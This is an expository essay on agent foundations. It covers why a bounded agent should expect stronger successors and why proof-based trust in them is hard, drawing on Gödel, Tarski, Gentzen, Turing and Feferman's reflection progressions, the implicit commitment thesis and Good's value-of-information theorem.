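# Why a Bounded Agent Should Expect Stronger Successors, and Why That Makes Trusting Them Hard

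## Agents, successors and what trusting one involves

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what it takes for something to hold beliefs, pursue goals and make decisions. One of its long-standing problems concerns agents that leave later decisions to a successor that may reason better than they do now. The successor could be a student's future self who knows more after ten years, a program's rewritten version of itself, or a machine that an engineer builds to take over her work. The original agent has limited time, memory and knowledge, and cannot work through the successor's decisions in advance. The problem is how it can still have good grounds for letting the successor act, and how much it must assume about its own reasoning to have those grounds.

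### A program asked to approve its replacement

The online forum post *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* illustrates the problem with a small game. The player is a computer program, X, that receives one of two questions. Either someone offers X chocolate, or someone shows X the source code of another program, Y, and asks whether X accepts Y as its successor. X wins if it says yes to chocolate and so does every Y that X accepts, every Z that such a Y accepts, and so on without end. If any of these programs refuses chocolate, X loses. Here we suppose that Y is a rewritten version of X, perhaps a faster one, that will run in X's place.

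X can win easily if it turns down enough possible successors. It can refuse every successor, which is safe but rules out all improvement. It can accept only programs whose source code matches its own exactly, but then it refuses a program that behaves identically and differs only in the name of one variable. Or it can accept Y only when there is a mathematical proof that Y is a winner. Under this last rule, X turns down even an exact copy of itself, for reasons that go back to Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of proof. A careful engineer would probably still like this rule best, because it depends on what Y does rather than how Y is written.

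The game is a toy example, but people do build systems that revise their own output or train on their own generated data. *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026) surveys 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 on self-improvement.

X in this story is the *predecessor*, the agent that chooses or reasons now. Y is the *successor*, the later self, modified self or newly built agent that will act after it. Any real X or Y would also be a *bounded agent*, with limited computing time, memory and knowledge, so it would not have worked out everything that follows from what it knows. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that the classical theorems about systems that reason about themselves assume unlimited resources for writing and checking proofs. The chocolate game does too, because its X can consult an oracle,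 an imaginary device that reveals at once whether a statement has a proof from the standard axioms of arithmetic. This simplifies the puzzle but removes one of the main reasons X would want a better successor.

### Why a later self counts as a successor

X could hand over to Y in several ways. It could write Y to a separate file, start it and shut down. It could edit its own code while running. Or it could leave its code alone and keep reading and storing what it learns, so that its answers tomorrow differ from today's. People would ordinarily call the first building something, the second changing oneself and the third just learning.

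The question of how these relate doesn't arise in most formal models of decision-making, because they put the agent outside the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with a video-game player called Alexei. (Both authors were researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, which published much of the work on this subject.) Alexei sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his head, and nothing in the game can alter him because no part of him is inside it. The paper's other character, Emmy, lives inside the world she acts on. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store a full model of it, and she is made of the same stuff as everything else in it, so her own actions can change her.

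X is in Emmy's position. Its code and memory are patterns on a disk, which is one more object X can write to. X could edit its existing program or write a new file. If both methods leave exactly the same program on the machine tomorrow, that program will accept and refuse the same chocolate either way. In both cases, X has to work out what tomorrow's program will do and whether that is good enough. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that the future self has no privileged status for an agent inside its world, and that building a successor with one's own goals is not deeply different from keeping one's goals the same over time.

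The difficulty differs between a later self and a newly built agent. A later self starts with the earlier self's goals, but those goals may drift. The builder of a new agent has to put the goals in, and Demski and Garrabrant say she faces this task more directly than someone who delegates to her own future self. An agent may not fully understand what it wants, and if it cannot specify its goals exactly, it will struggle to guarantee that a successor serves them.

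### What a proof can settle

The third rule in the chocolate game relied on proof, as does much of the work on successors. In logic, a *theory* is a set of axioms and rules of inference in a formal language. A *proof* in that theory is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by one of the rules. Suppose X's theory about Y has the ordinary rules of logic and two axioms, "Y accepts every bar of chocolate in a red wrapper" and "the next bar is in a red wrapper". X can then derive "Y accepts the next bar", and a machine could check every step using only the form of the sentences.

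The literature uses richer theories than this, usually Peano arithmetic, whose axioms describe the addition and multiplication of whole numbers. Peano arithmetic can also describe programs, because a programmer can encode any source code as a number. "Program Y answers yes to chocolate" then becomes a statement about numbers, and the theory may be able to prove it.

A theory is *consistent* if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. If X adds the axiom "Y refuses the next bar" to its theory, the theory becomes inconsistent. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so X could then prove that any program is a winner, and its acceptance rule would have it accept them all.

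*Soundness* is a stronger property than consistency. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. Suppose Y's code has a bug that makes it refuse every tenth red bar. X's original two axioms are still consistent, since they don't conflict, but the axiom about red wrappers is false. If the next bar is a tenth one, X has a valid proof of a false sentence. A sound theory is always consistent, because a sentence and its negation cannot both be true, but this example shows that a consistent theory need not be sound. When X accepts successors because of proofs, it relies on its theory being sound, and checking the steps of those proofs will not reveal a false axiom.

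### Acting without a proof

X will usually have no proof either way about the things it cares about. Suppose the chocolate now arrives in sealed boxes, some of them empty. Opening a full box is worth 10 units to X, and opening an empty one is worth −4. Numbers like these, which measure how much an agent wants an outcome, are *utilities*. A *probability* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly an agent expects something. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) also uses probabilities to represent an agent's subjective beliefs, not objective facts of the situation. Two programs with different information can therefore give the same box different probabilities of being full without either having made a mistake.

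The *expected utility* of an action is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of the probability of each outcome times its utility. If X thinks a box is as likely full as empty, opening it has an expected utility of

½ × 10 + ½ × (−4) = 3.

Leaving the box shut is worth 0, so an X that maximises expected utility opens it. If X thinks there is only a one in five chance that the box is full, the expected utility of opening it drops to 2 − 3.2 = −1.2, so X leaves it shut.

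Now suppose a box carries a reliable label: "full if the millionth decimal digit of π is even, otherwise empty". X knows what π is and how to compute its digits, so it needs no more information about the world. But if X has a thousandth of a second to answer and the computation takes longer, X does not know whether the box is full. This is *logical uncertainty*, uncertainty about facts that an agent could compute but has not. (Demski and colleagues prefer the name "computational uncertainty".) Five of the ten digits are even, so ½ is a reasonable degree of belief for X. A faster Y could finish the computation and be certain without observing anything X had not.

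Standard probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty. Its ideal reasoner is logically omniscient, meaning that it already knows every consequence of its beliefs, so it would assign a probability of 0 or 1 to the digit being even from the start. Demski and Garrabrant describe the opposite extreme, an agent that is certain of the exact mathematical description of its universe but ignorant of most of what that description implies. They compare logic to a tree that grows from its axioms and that no bounded agent ever sees fully grown.

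The usual defence of the laws of probability is that anyone whose beliefs break them will accept some set of bets that is certain to lose money, known as a Dutch book. This defence is also weaker here, because someone who has already computed the millionth digit can sell X an even-odds bet that X is certain to lose, however carefully X has reasoned. Demski and colleagues reply that this is not a fair test of rationality, because the bookmaker knows something the bettor does not. That seems right, but it leaves unclear what X "knows", since some consequences of its beliefs take a moment to work out and others would take years. A theory of bounded agents needs some other standard for beliefs that are still being worked out, and X needs one too if it is to judge Y's.

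### Three questions inside the word "trust"

When X asks whether it can trust Y, it may be asking about Y's beliefs, Y's goals, or how Y uses both to make choices.

*Are the successor's beliefs accurate?* Y might be 90 per cent confident of finding chocolate in a kind of box that contains it only one time in five. Y would then open every such box it met, and X would lose an average of 1.2 units a box, so it would be better off if Y left them all shut.

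*Does the successor pursue the predecessor's goals?* Y might predict the contents of every box perfectly but collect only the wrappers. Y's better predictions would then not help X, and could make things worse if Y used them to get wrappers by throwing chocolate away.

*Will its choices be good, given both?* Suppose Y estimates probabilities well and values chocolate as X does, but opens a box only when it is certain that the box is full. This decision rule will make Y pass over a box with a 0.9 chance of chocolate, even though opening it has an expected utility of 9 − 0.4 = 8.6.

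Evidence on one of these points is not necessarily evidence on the others. A long record of correct predictions, for instance, does not show what Y will do with them. X can also form a view on all three without knowing Y's exact choices. *Vingean reflection*, a reference article on reasoning about agents whose exact actions one cannot predict, gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers did not know what moves it would make, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations of a game. From this they concluded that it was trying to win, which is a judgement about its goal, and that it reasoned effectively to that end, which is a judgement about its competence. People treat their own later selves in much the same way. Demski and Garrabrant observe that a driver plans the route to a new city without planning her steps, and counts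 on her future self to manage the rest. The more capable the successor, the more the predecessor has to depend on such abstract judgements. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, notes that an agent able to predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart.

### Trust as not preferring to modify

Demski and colleagues give a definition that combines the three questions. It involves two "agent-moments", the trustor and the trustee, each of which is an agent at the time of a single decision. The trustor trusts the trustee when, given the opportunity to modify the trustee, it does not prefer to do so. Any claim of trust must state the set of possible modifications it covers.

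Suppose agent X can make any edit on a given list to agent Y before Y runs. X uses its own beliefs and utilities to compare the expected utility of each edit with that of leaving Y alone. X trusts Y if no edit has a higher expected utility. If Y has inaccurate beliefs, goals that differ from X's or a poor decision rule, X may prefer an edit, provided that X can see the fault and the list contains a fix.

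Both provisos matter. Suppose Y opens only boxes it is certain about, and the only edit available to X would make Y refuse every box. X leaves Y alone and so, by the definition, trusts it. If X could also make Y open any box with positive expected utility, X would no longer trust Y, although Y is unchanged. A theorem that establishes trust relative to a short list of edits is therefore much weaker than one that allows almost any edit, and "X trusts Y" is not very informative unless the available edits are specified.

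The definition is also based on what X prefers, and X can be wrong. If X has overlooked the bug in every tenth bar, it will trust a Y that does not deserve trust. If X is mistaken about red wrappers, it may want to "repair" a Y that knows better. Demski and colleagues ask when humans can *justifiably* trust an AI system's decisions, and the definition alone does not establish whether trust is justified.

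Under this definition, X can trust Y while expecting it to do terribly, provided X finds no edit that would help. That may be an odd use of the word, but the definition is useful because it bears on which properties last. An agent that does not want to change its later self will leave that self's properties in place, including any safeguards its designers cared about. Demski and colleagues say that a set of properties *tiles* when agents that have those properties are not motivated to change them, so that the properties repeat over time like tiles across a floor. Tiling is also a test for decision theories, since a theory that advises its followers to switch to a different one is in some sense inconsistent. The definition of trust also covers separate agents. The same paper applies it to humans who assess AI systems, and to AI systems that should be content to let humans modify them or shut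 them down.

In the chocolate game, X has to consider more than Y's own conduct. Suppose Y always says yes to chocolate but accepts any program as its successor. Y will never refuse a bar, but it may eventually hand over to a Z that does, so X loses by accepting Y. X therefore has to assess how Y judges Z, and Y has to assess which successors Z would approve.

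## Stronger systems vouch for weaker ones (1931 to 1962)

Suppose Y acts only on what it can prove. X could then approve Y without foreseeing any of its choices, provided X had grounds to believe that whatever Y proves is true. Logicians in the 1930s studied a question of this form because they were worried about contradictions in mathematics. They found that proving a theory consistent or sound generally requires some principle that the theory lacks. This requirement suits a supervisor who knows more than the machine she supervises, but it is awkward for X, which wants Y because Y may reason better than X does.

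### Why a theory cannot prove its own consistency

In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert asked for a proof that the axioms of arithmetic never lead to a contradiction. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem of 1931 limits where such a proof can come from. Roughly, no consistent system with a certain amount of elementary arithmetic can prove its own consistency (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*). The theorem also requires that a machine can tell whether any given sentence is an axiom. Both conditions hold for Peano arithmetic (PA) and for ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, which are more than enough for ordinary mathematics.

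The proof starts from the fact that numbers can encode proofs as well as programs. The consistency of a theory T can then be expressed as Con(T), the statement that no number encodes a proof in T of 0 = 1. Gödel also constructed a sentence G that is true exactly when T has no proof of G. If T proved G, it would also prove that T has a proof of G, because checking a proof is a finite calculation that T can reproduce. This contradicts G, so T would be inconsistent. A consistent T therefore has no proof of G, which makes G true.

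This argument is itself reasoning about numbers, and T is strong enough to carry it out. *Gödel's theorems* (Detlefsen 1998) describes the essential step as proving "if Con(T), then G" inside T. If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G in one more step, which only an inconsistent T can do.

The theorem concerns only what T can derive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, for many theories, people can still have a conclusive argument for consistency from outside the theory. A proof of Con(T) inside T would not reassure anyone who doubted T, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. The main problem for X is that it also lacks Con(T) as a premise whenever it reasons about other programs that use T.

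### Why truth needs a richer language

A consistent Y can still be wrong, so X would rather know that Y's theory is sound. Alfred Tarski's work of 1933 implies that X may not even be able to state this. Tarski asked what a definition of "true sentence" for a formal language has to achieve. His test, Convention T, was that the definition should yield every statement of the following pattern, one for each sentence of the language:

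"2 + 2 = 4" is true if and only if 2 + 2 = 4.

Suppose that some formula of arithmetic passed this test for the language of arithmetic. Gödel's method would then produce a sentence amounting to "this sentence is not true", which Convention T would make true if and only if it was not true. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions* explains, Tarski concluded that a definition of truth for one language has to come from an essentially stronger *metalanguage*, a language for talking about the first.

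Set theory can serve as the metalanguage for arithmetic. In set theory, one can define truth for arithmetic by following how its sentences are built. For example, "F and G" is true when F and G both are, and "for every number x, F(x)" is true when F holds of each number. Combining these clauses into a single definition requires an infinite relation that covers all formulas at once, and such objects can't be described in the language of arithmetic. Set theory, in turn, can't define truth for all of its own sentences. Mathematicians usually define truth for set theory informally, in English, although Azriel Levy found formal definitions that work for sentences up to any fixed level of complexity.

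A theory can get close to "everything T proves is true" without a word for truth. It can use a *reflection principle*, which in its local form has one instance for each sentence φ:

if T proves φ, then φ.

Consistency is in effect the special case where φ is 0 = 1, as Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, notes. A consistent T therefore cannot prove every instance of its own reflection principle. (Löb's theorem is sharper: T proves the instance for φ only when it already proves φ.)

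### Gentzen's proof that arithmetic is consistent

Gerhard Gentzen proved in 1936 that PA is consistent, using a principle about *ordinals*, which extend counting past the finite numbers. The ordinal ω comes after 0, 1, 2 and all the other finite numbers, followed by ω + 1, and much later by ω², ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. ε₀ is the first ordinal after all of these. Every sequence of ever smaller ordinals stops after finitely many steps, however large the first one is.

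Gentzen assigned an ordinal below ε₀ to each proof in Peano arithmetic (PA). He then showed how to turn any proof of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal. A contradiction in PA would therefore start an endless descent through the ordinals, which is impossible. PA can prove for each particular ordinal below ε₀ that every descent from it ends, but it cannot prove this for all of them at once.

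Apart from this one principle, Gentzen needed only a weak arithmetic that applies induction to very simple formulas. His system is neither stronger nor weaker than PA, because each proves things the other does not. So a system can prove another consistent without proving everything the other proves. But PA cannot prove Gentzen's system consistent in return. PA can prove that Gentzen's system proves Con(PA), and therefore that any contradiction in PA would lead to one in Gentzen's system. If PA also proved Gentzen's system consistent, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

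Gentzen regarded his methods as less controversial than those of PA. But his proof reassures only someone who finds induction up to ε₀ more obvious than ordinary arithmetic, and many people probably don't.

### Supervising a machine that acts on proofs

Imagine a row of sealed boxes in which box n contains chocolate if the nth decimal digit of π is even, and is otherwise empty. A machine searches through all proofs in PA one by one, and opens box n when it finds a proof that the nth digit is even. Its supervisor reasons in ZFC and wants to be sure the machine will never open an empty box.

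She can prove PA sound in four steps. First, she uses ZFC's axiom of infinity to obtain the set of all whole numbers. Second, she defines truth for sentences about that set, as Tarski described. Third, she checks that the axioms of PA are true. The only interesting case is induction, which says that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. In ZFC the numbers with the property form a set. This set contains 0, and it contains n + 1 whenever it contains n, so it contains every number. Fourth, she checks that the rules of inference lead only from truths to truths, so every line of every PA proof is true.

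It follows that the machine opens only full boxes. The supervisor reaches this conclusion without computing any digits of π or predicting which boxes the machine will open. The argument depends on the axiom of infinity because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ZFC without that axiom has the same proof-theoretic strength as PA.

With the theories swapped, the machine searches ZFC proofs and the supervisor reasons in PA. The first decimal digit of π is 1, so box 1 is empty. If ZFC were inconsistent, it would prove that this digit is even, and the machine would eventually open the box. A PA proof that the machine never opens an empty box would therefore give a PA proof of Con(ZFC). But ZFC can reproduce every PA proof, so it would then prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem would mean it is inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, the supervisor cannot certify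 the machine.

She can still approve opening a single box if she works out the digit herself, but then she hardly needs the machine. Someone whose theory matches the machine's is not much better off. Weaver describes a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems in the system the machine itself uses. The machine cannot act just because the assistant reports that it has proved a theorem. It has to get the proof and check it line by line.

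The supervisor who uses ZFC has a similar problem with her own system. Her certificate is only as reliable as ZFC, and she cannot prove from ZFC's axioms that ZFC is consistent.

### Adding the missing statement

One remedy is to adopt the missing statement as a new axiom. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) credits Alan Turing with the thought that anyone who endorses a reasonable theory has a principled way of extending it, which is to add its consistency statement. Turing developed this into his *ordinal logics* of 1939. Let T(0) be a base theory such as PA, and let

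T(n+1) = T(n) + Con(T(n)).

If the base theory is sound, Gödel's second theorem implies that each theory in the sequence is strictly stronger than the last (*Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic*, 2016). The sequence continues past the finite stages, with T(ω) combining all the T(n), T(ω+1) adding Con(T(ω)), and so on through the ordinals.

Turing proved that for any true sentence of the form "every number has property P", where a finite calculation settles whether a given number has P, some version of T(ω+1) proves the sentence. This is a surprisingly strong result to get from statements of consistency, and it depends on T(ω+1) having more than one version. Writing down Con(T(ω)) requires a program that lists the axioms of T(ω), and each program that does so gives a version of T(ω+1).

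Turing's construction uses this choice. His program lists the axioms of T(0), T(1), T(2) and so on, while checking whether each of 0, 1, 2, ... has P. If it ever finds a number without P, it adds to its list the statement that the list itself is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, the list would then be inconsistent. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves that a counterexample to the sentence would make the list inconsistent. One axiom of T(ω+1) is that the list is consistent, so T(ω+1) proves that there is no counterexample.

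If every number has P, the program never makes the switch, and its list is exactly T(ω). But nobody can know this without already knowing that every number has P. Turing commented, "This completeness theorem as usual is of no value" (quoted in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*).

Solomon Feferman extended the method in 1962. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, recount that Turing had also considered adding the whole local reflection principle at each step. He conjectured that every true sentence of arithmetic would then turn up at some stage, under some description of the ordinals. Feferman refuted this, but he proved the same claim for a stronger principle, *uniform reflection*:

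for every number x, if T proves φ(x), then φ(x).

The difference shows when T proves φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on separately but has no proof of "for every x, φ(x)". Uniform reflection lets us turn a proof that T proves every case into a proof of the general statement.

Feferman's proof gives an upper limit of ω^(ω^(ω+1)) on the number of steps needed. Pakhomov and colleagues find exact limits for sentences of different complexity. They regard the existence of a limit as a negative result, because if every truth can be proved within a fixed number of steps, the number of steps cannot measure how strong a truth is. As in Turing's proof, the result depends largely on unusual descriptions of the axioms. With natural descriptions of the ordinals, the number of steps does reflect strength. No single description yields all the truths, because it would give a consistent theory with mechanically listable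 axioms that proved every true sentence of Turing's simple form, and no such theory exists.

T(n) cannot justify the step to T(n+1) in either progression, because it does not prove the new axiom. T(n+1) does prove it, but only because it was added as an axiom. T(n+1) also contains everything in T(n), so any doubts about T(n) also apply to T(n+1).

Even a consistent starting point does not make the step safe. Let T(0) be PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, it cannot refute this axiom, so T(0) is consistent and Con(T(0)) is true. But T(0) proves that PA is inconsistent, and hence that T(0), which includes PA, is inconsistent too. T(1) therefore contains a contradiction. An X that moved from T(0) to T(1) would have added a true sentence to a consistent theory, yet it could now prove that every program is a winner.

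### Does accepting a theory commit one to its soundness?

Many logicians would say that X doesn't need a proof here, because it is odd to accept a theory and yet doubt that it is consistent. The standard statement of this view, which Brauer (2022) takes from Walter Dean in *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis*, is that anyone who accepts the axioms of a mathematical theory is thereby committed to further statements in the same language that the axioms do not settle. This is the *implicit commitment thesis*, and the usual candidates for the further statements are reflection principles. *Reflecting on believability* calls justifying the step from the axioms to these statements one of the fundamental problems in the epistemology of mathematics.

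The obvious argument is that the axioms are true and the rules preserve truth, so every theorem is true. Brauer objects that this relies on a disputed theory of truth. Anyone who accepts that theory can also prove the reflection principle, so their commitment to the principle is no longer implicit. The question is then why anyone should accept the theory of truth. The ZFC supervisor was in this position, since she proved PA sound using axioms that PA lacks.

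Brauer's own argument uses certainty, which he defines as having no mathematical grounds for doubt. Suppose someone is certain of the axioms of S but doubts the conditional "if S proves φ, then φ". The doubt has grounds only if there is a plausible scenario in which S proves φ but φ is false. At least one axiom would also be false in that scenario, which certainty about the axioms rules out. So the person is in a position to be certain of the conditional too. The same argument then applies to S with its reflection principle added, and so on for stronger systems built the same way.

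This seems right for very secure theories such as basic arithmetic, but it doesn't extend easily to the rest of what an agent believes. Brauer doubts that the argument works for theories that people believe with much less than certainty. For those, he mentions the weaker claim that someone engaged in mathematical inquiry is entitled by default to assume that her theory is consistent. An agent's theory of the world would contain many uncertain axioms, like X's axiom about red wrappers. If X is 99 per cent confident in each of a hundred such axioms, and their errors are independent, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one is false. So it would be strange to insist that X is committed to the soundness of the whole list.

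Dean's objection applies even to secure theories. He argues that some views of arithmetic justify one theory and nothing stronger. One is William Tait's account of finitism, on which a finitist may accept each theorem of a weak system called primitive recursive arithmetic. Another is Daniel Isaacson's thesis that PA captures everything one can see to be true from a grasp of the numbers alone. If either view is coherent, someone can accept a theory without being committed to anything stronger.

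Brauer replies that Tait's finitist accepts the theorems one at a time. To accept the system as a whole, the finitist would need a general notion of a function, which finitism does not supply. Brauer therefore restricts the thesis to people who accept a theory under a description they recognise. He concedes more to Isaacson, granting that a creature could reason with the axioms of PA without a general concept of proof, and that the thesis would not apply to it. That exception is unlikely to help a designer, because an agent that judges successors by what they prove must have some concept of proof.

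A recent formal treatment tries to derive the commitment from weaker assumptions. Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, assume only two rules:

- *Invariance.* If a very weak arithmetic can verify that every proof in one theory converts efficiently into a proof in another, then the second theory carries all the commitments of the first.
- *Reflection.* If that weak arithmetic can verify that φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all axioms of a theory, then the theory carries a commitment to "for every x, φ(x)".

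Neither rule alone has to commit anyone to more than an ordinary theory already proves, but together they yield uniform reflection. Given a formula φ, T already proves every sentence of the form "if the number a encodes a proof in T of φ(b), then φ(b)", for particular numbers a and b. If a does encode such a proof, T can prove φ(b) the same way, and if it does not, T can confirm this by calculation. Adding all these sentences as axioms therefore doesn't change what T proves, so by invariance the commitments stay the same. Every instance is now an axiom, so the second rule adds the generalisation over all a and b, which is uniform reflection for φ.

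Someone who agrees with Dean can still reject the second rule, because it supplies the step from many instances to a general claim, which a finitist refuses to take. The first rule, invariance, is also hard to reconcile with Brauer's version of the thesis. He ties commitment to one recognised description of a theory, while invariance extends it to any description provably equivalent in a weak arithmetic.

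### Which successors the thesis would cover

Suppose the thesis is correct and X accepts a theory T. X may then also accept "if T proves φ, then φ", and on that basis approve a successor Y that acts on proofs in T. T alone would not justify this approval. But X now reasons with T plus its reflection principle, so a Y that uses only T is weaker than X. If Y also uses the reflection principle, X must take a further step to approve it. Łełyk and Nicolai study such repeated steps and use them to justify Feferman's iterations of uniform reflection.

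So the thesis covers successors like X and also some stronger ones, whose extra strength comes from reflecting on axioms X already accepts, provided X can recognise each step as reflection on a theory it accepts. Turing's program fails this requirement because X cannot tell that the program lists the intended axioms unless X already knows the result it is trying to prove.

The thesis does not cover a Y that uses ZFC when X accepts only PA. As Brauer notes, ZFC properly includes PA together with its local reflection principle, and accepting PA does not commit X to the existence of an infinite set. The thesis also does not cover a Y that has learned new facts about the world, and this is the kind of successor whose choices X can predict least. To trust either kind of Y, X would need some evidence about where Y's new axioms came from.

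## Why a successor should be expected to be stronger, and what follows (1965 to 2019)

X will seldom have the advantage over its successors that the ZFC supervisor had over a machine that used PA, and it will be least able to check the successors it has most reason to want.

### The argument for expecting growth

The argument has four premises:

1. X has not worked out everything that follows from what it already knows.
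2. X will go on observing and thinking.
3. X keeps what it learns.
4. X rewrites itself, or builds another agent to act for it, only where it sees an advantage in doing so.

If X keeps learning and forgets nothing, tomorrow's X will have everything today's X has, plus some new observations and finished calculations. We also assume that X rewrites its program or builds a new agent only if it sees an advantage, since writing a Y that would do exactly what X would have done isn't worth the effort. In each case, X should expect its successor to be better informed or better at reasoning.

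The statistician I. J. Good made a well-known argument of this kind about machines in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Since people had managed to build the first one, it could presumably design an even better machine, which could then do the same. This last step would fail if the first ultraintelligent machine were already close to the limit of what is possible, or if each improvement were much harder to find than the one before.

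Good also wrote that someone would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, in a passage that the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quotes in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). The forecast was wrong, but the four premises don't depend on any date, or on machines surpassing people. They apply just as well to a student, or to a chess program that saves its analysis overnight.

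Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent smaller than its world may not be capable enough to achieve its goals, but it can make tools, make successors, or learn. They add that tools and successors are worth making only if they are more capable than the agent. In MIRI's *Robust Delegation*, the web version of the same discussion, they ask for a theory that can handle arbitrarily capable successors, including an agent that learns for so many years that it becomes much smarter than its past self.

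### What free information is worth

Good proved a theorem in 1967 that supports the argument by showing that, under certain assumptions, free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision.

Suppose each box is equally likely to be full or empty. X still gains 10 units by opening a full box, but now loses 8 by opening an empty one. The expected utility of opening a box is ½ × 10 − ½ × 8 = 1, and the utility of leaving it shut is 0, so X opens every box and gains an average of 1 unit per box.

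Now X gets a free scanner that is right 80 per cent of the time, whether the box is full or empty. After a "full" reading, opening the box is worth an average of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 8 = 6.4. After an "empty" reading it is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 8 = −4.4, so X leaves the box shut and gets 0. Each reading comes up half the time, so X now averages ½ × 6.4 + ½ × 0 = 3.2.

The general proof works the same way. Each entry below is the probability of a reading multiplied by the expected utility of an act after that reading.

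| | "Full" reading | "Empty" reading |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 3.2 | −2.2 |
| Leave shut | 0 | 0 |

Without the scanner, X has to choose one row and take both its entries, and the better row adds up to 1. With the scanner, X can choose the better entry in each column, which gives 3.2. The best entries from each column always add up to at least as much as the best row, and they add up to more only if the best act depends on the reading. If the scanner were right only 55 per cent of the time, opening a box after an "empty" reading would still be worth 4.5 − 4.4 = 0.1, so X would open every box anyway and the scanner would add nothing.

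Others saw this before Good. Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that Frank Ramsey sketched a version in two manuscript pages in the 1920s, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, identifies a 1931 paper by Hosiasson as another forerunner.

So far the theorem covers only new observations. Skyrms extends it to learning by thought alone, as when X computes the millionth digit of π. His condition is that X's present beliefs follow its later ones. If X learned only that an hour of computing would leave it 90 per cent confident that the box is full, it should be 90 per cent confident now. If this holds for every belief X might end up with, X's present probability is the average of its possible later probabilities. Having the later probabilities before it acts then cannot lower X's expected utility. An hour spent computing the digit would raise X's expected utility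 from 1 to 5, since X would open the box if the digit were even and leave it shut otherwise.

Skyrms's condition is itself a form of trust, so the theorem gives X no independent reason to trust its later self. It shows that if X already regards its own thinking as a way of learning, it should want to think more. *Vingean reflection* makes the same point about a chess player deciding whether to think for another minute. She can't predict what she will think, but she wouldn't take the minute if she expected to use it looking for ways to lose.

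Skyrms also points out that the decision-maker must be certain of choosing well afterwards. His "compulsive loser" updates her beliefs correctly but then picks the worst act available, so information is no use to her. An agent that expects its later self to be irrational has to decide when, if ever, to defer to it.

### Exceptions

The theorem covers only information that can be obtained without changing anything else that matters. Skyrms gives a counterexample from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks it by lighting it, which uses up the match.

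According to Wheeler, the standard view is that every apparent exception to Good's theorem involves a hidden drawback of this kind. Schwarz disagrees in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. One of his cases does seem to involve such a drawback, since someone who wants to read a crime novel for the suspense would rather not learn who the villain is before choosing a book. Another is harder to explain away. A psychologist has predicted which of two boxes you would take if you had no evidence about them, and has put $1 in that box. If you choose without further evidence, you can expect to get the dollar. Someone now hands you a note that names the right box with 90 per cent reliability. If you read it you will follow it, and your expected winnings fall to 90 cents. Reading the note is free and damages nothing, but the psychologist put the dollar in the box you were expected to choose without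 reading it. (Schwarz assumes that the chooser treats the contents of the boxes as fixed.) A better-informed successor could do worse than X for the same reason, if other agents have planned around what X would do.

The premises can also fail in more ordinary ways.

- *Forgetting.* If X's disk is full, it must delete old records to store new ones, and tomorrow's X may know less about the boxes that matter.
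- *Damage.* A fault may corrupt X's memory or its code, so that it draws worse conclusions from more evidence.
- *Shrinking resources.* An X that is running out of battery may have to hand over to a smaller program that can run on what is left.
- *Cheap specialised helpers.* X might write a ten-line program that counts wrappers. The program is worse than X at everything, including counting wrappers, but it frees X to do something more valuable.

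This last case suggests that Demski and Garrabrant put their point too strongly, since a weak helper can be worth having if it takes almost no resources. In all four cases X may well be stronger than its successor, like the supervisor who reasoned in ZFC, and checking the successor is then much less of a problem.

The remaining weakness is the premise that X replaces itself only where it *sees* an advantage, because X can be mistaken. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2016 that giving perfectly rational agents the option to modify themselves is harmless. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) show that this is no longer true when rationality is bounded. Self-modification may then make an agent's performance deteriorate exponentially, and an agent that began with the right goals may gradually lose them. If each handover reduced an agent's performance by 5 per cent, for example, twenty handovers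 would leave it with 36 per cent of its original performance.

Choosing among many candidates makes mistakes of this kind more likely. Suppose X tests ten programs that are all exactly as good as X, and each test result is equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low. The chance that at least one program will appear better than X is 1,023 in 1,024. Demski and Garrabrant discuss this effect, known as the optimizer's curse. X therefore has reason to expect its chosen successor to be worse than the tests indicate, but if some of the candidates really are better, choosing the top scorer is still a sensible way to find one.

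### Four senses of "stronger"

Y could be stronger than X in at least four ways:

- *More information.* Y has observed things that X has not, such as a scanner reading.
- *More computation.* Y can carry out more steps before it has to answer.
- *A stronger theory.* Y's axioms prove everything X's do, and also some sentences that X could never prove, however long it searched.
- *A longer program.* The shortest program that behaves as Y does is longer than the shortest one that behaves as X does. The technical term for this length is *Kolmogorov complexity*. Padding Y's code with comments does not increase it.

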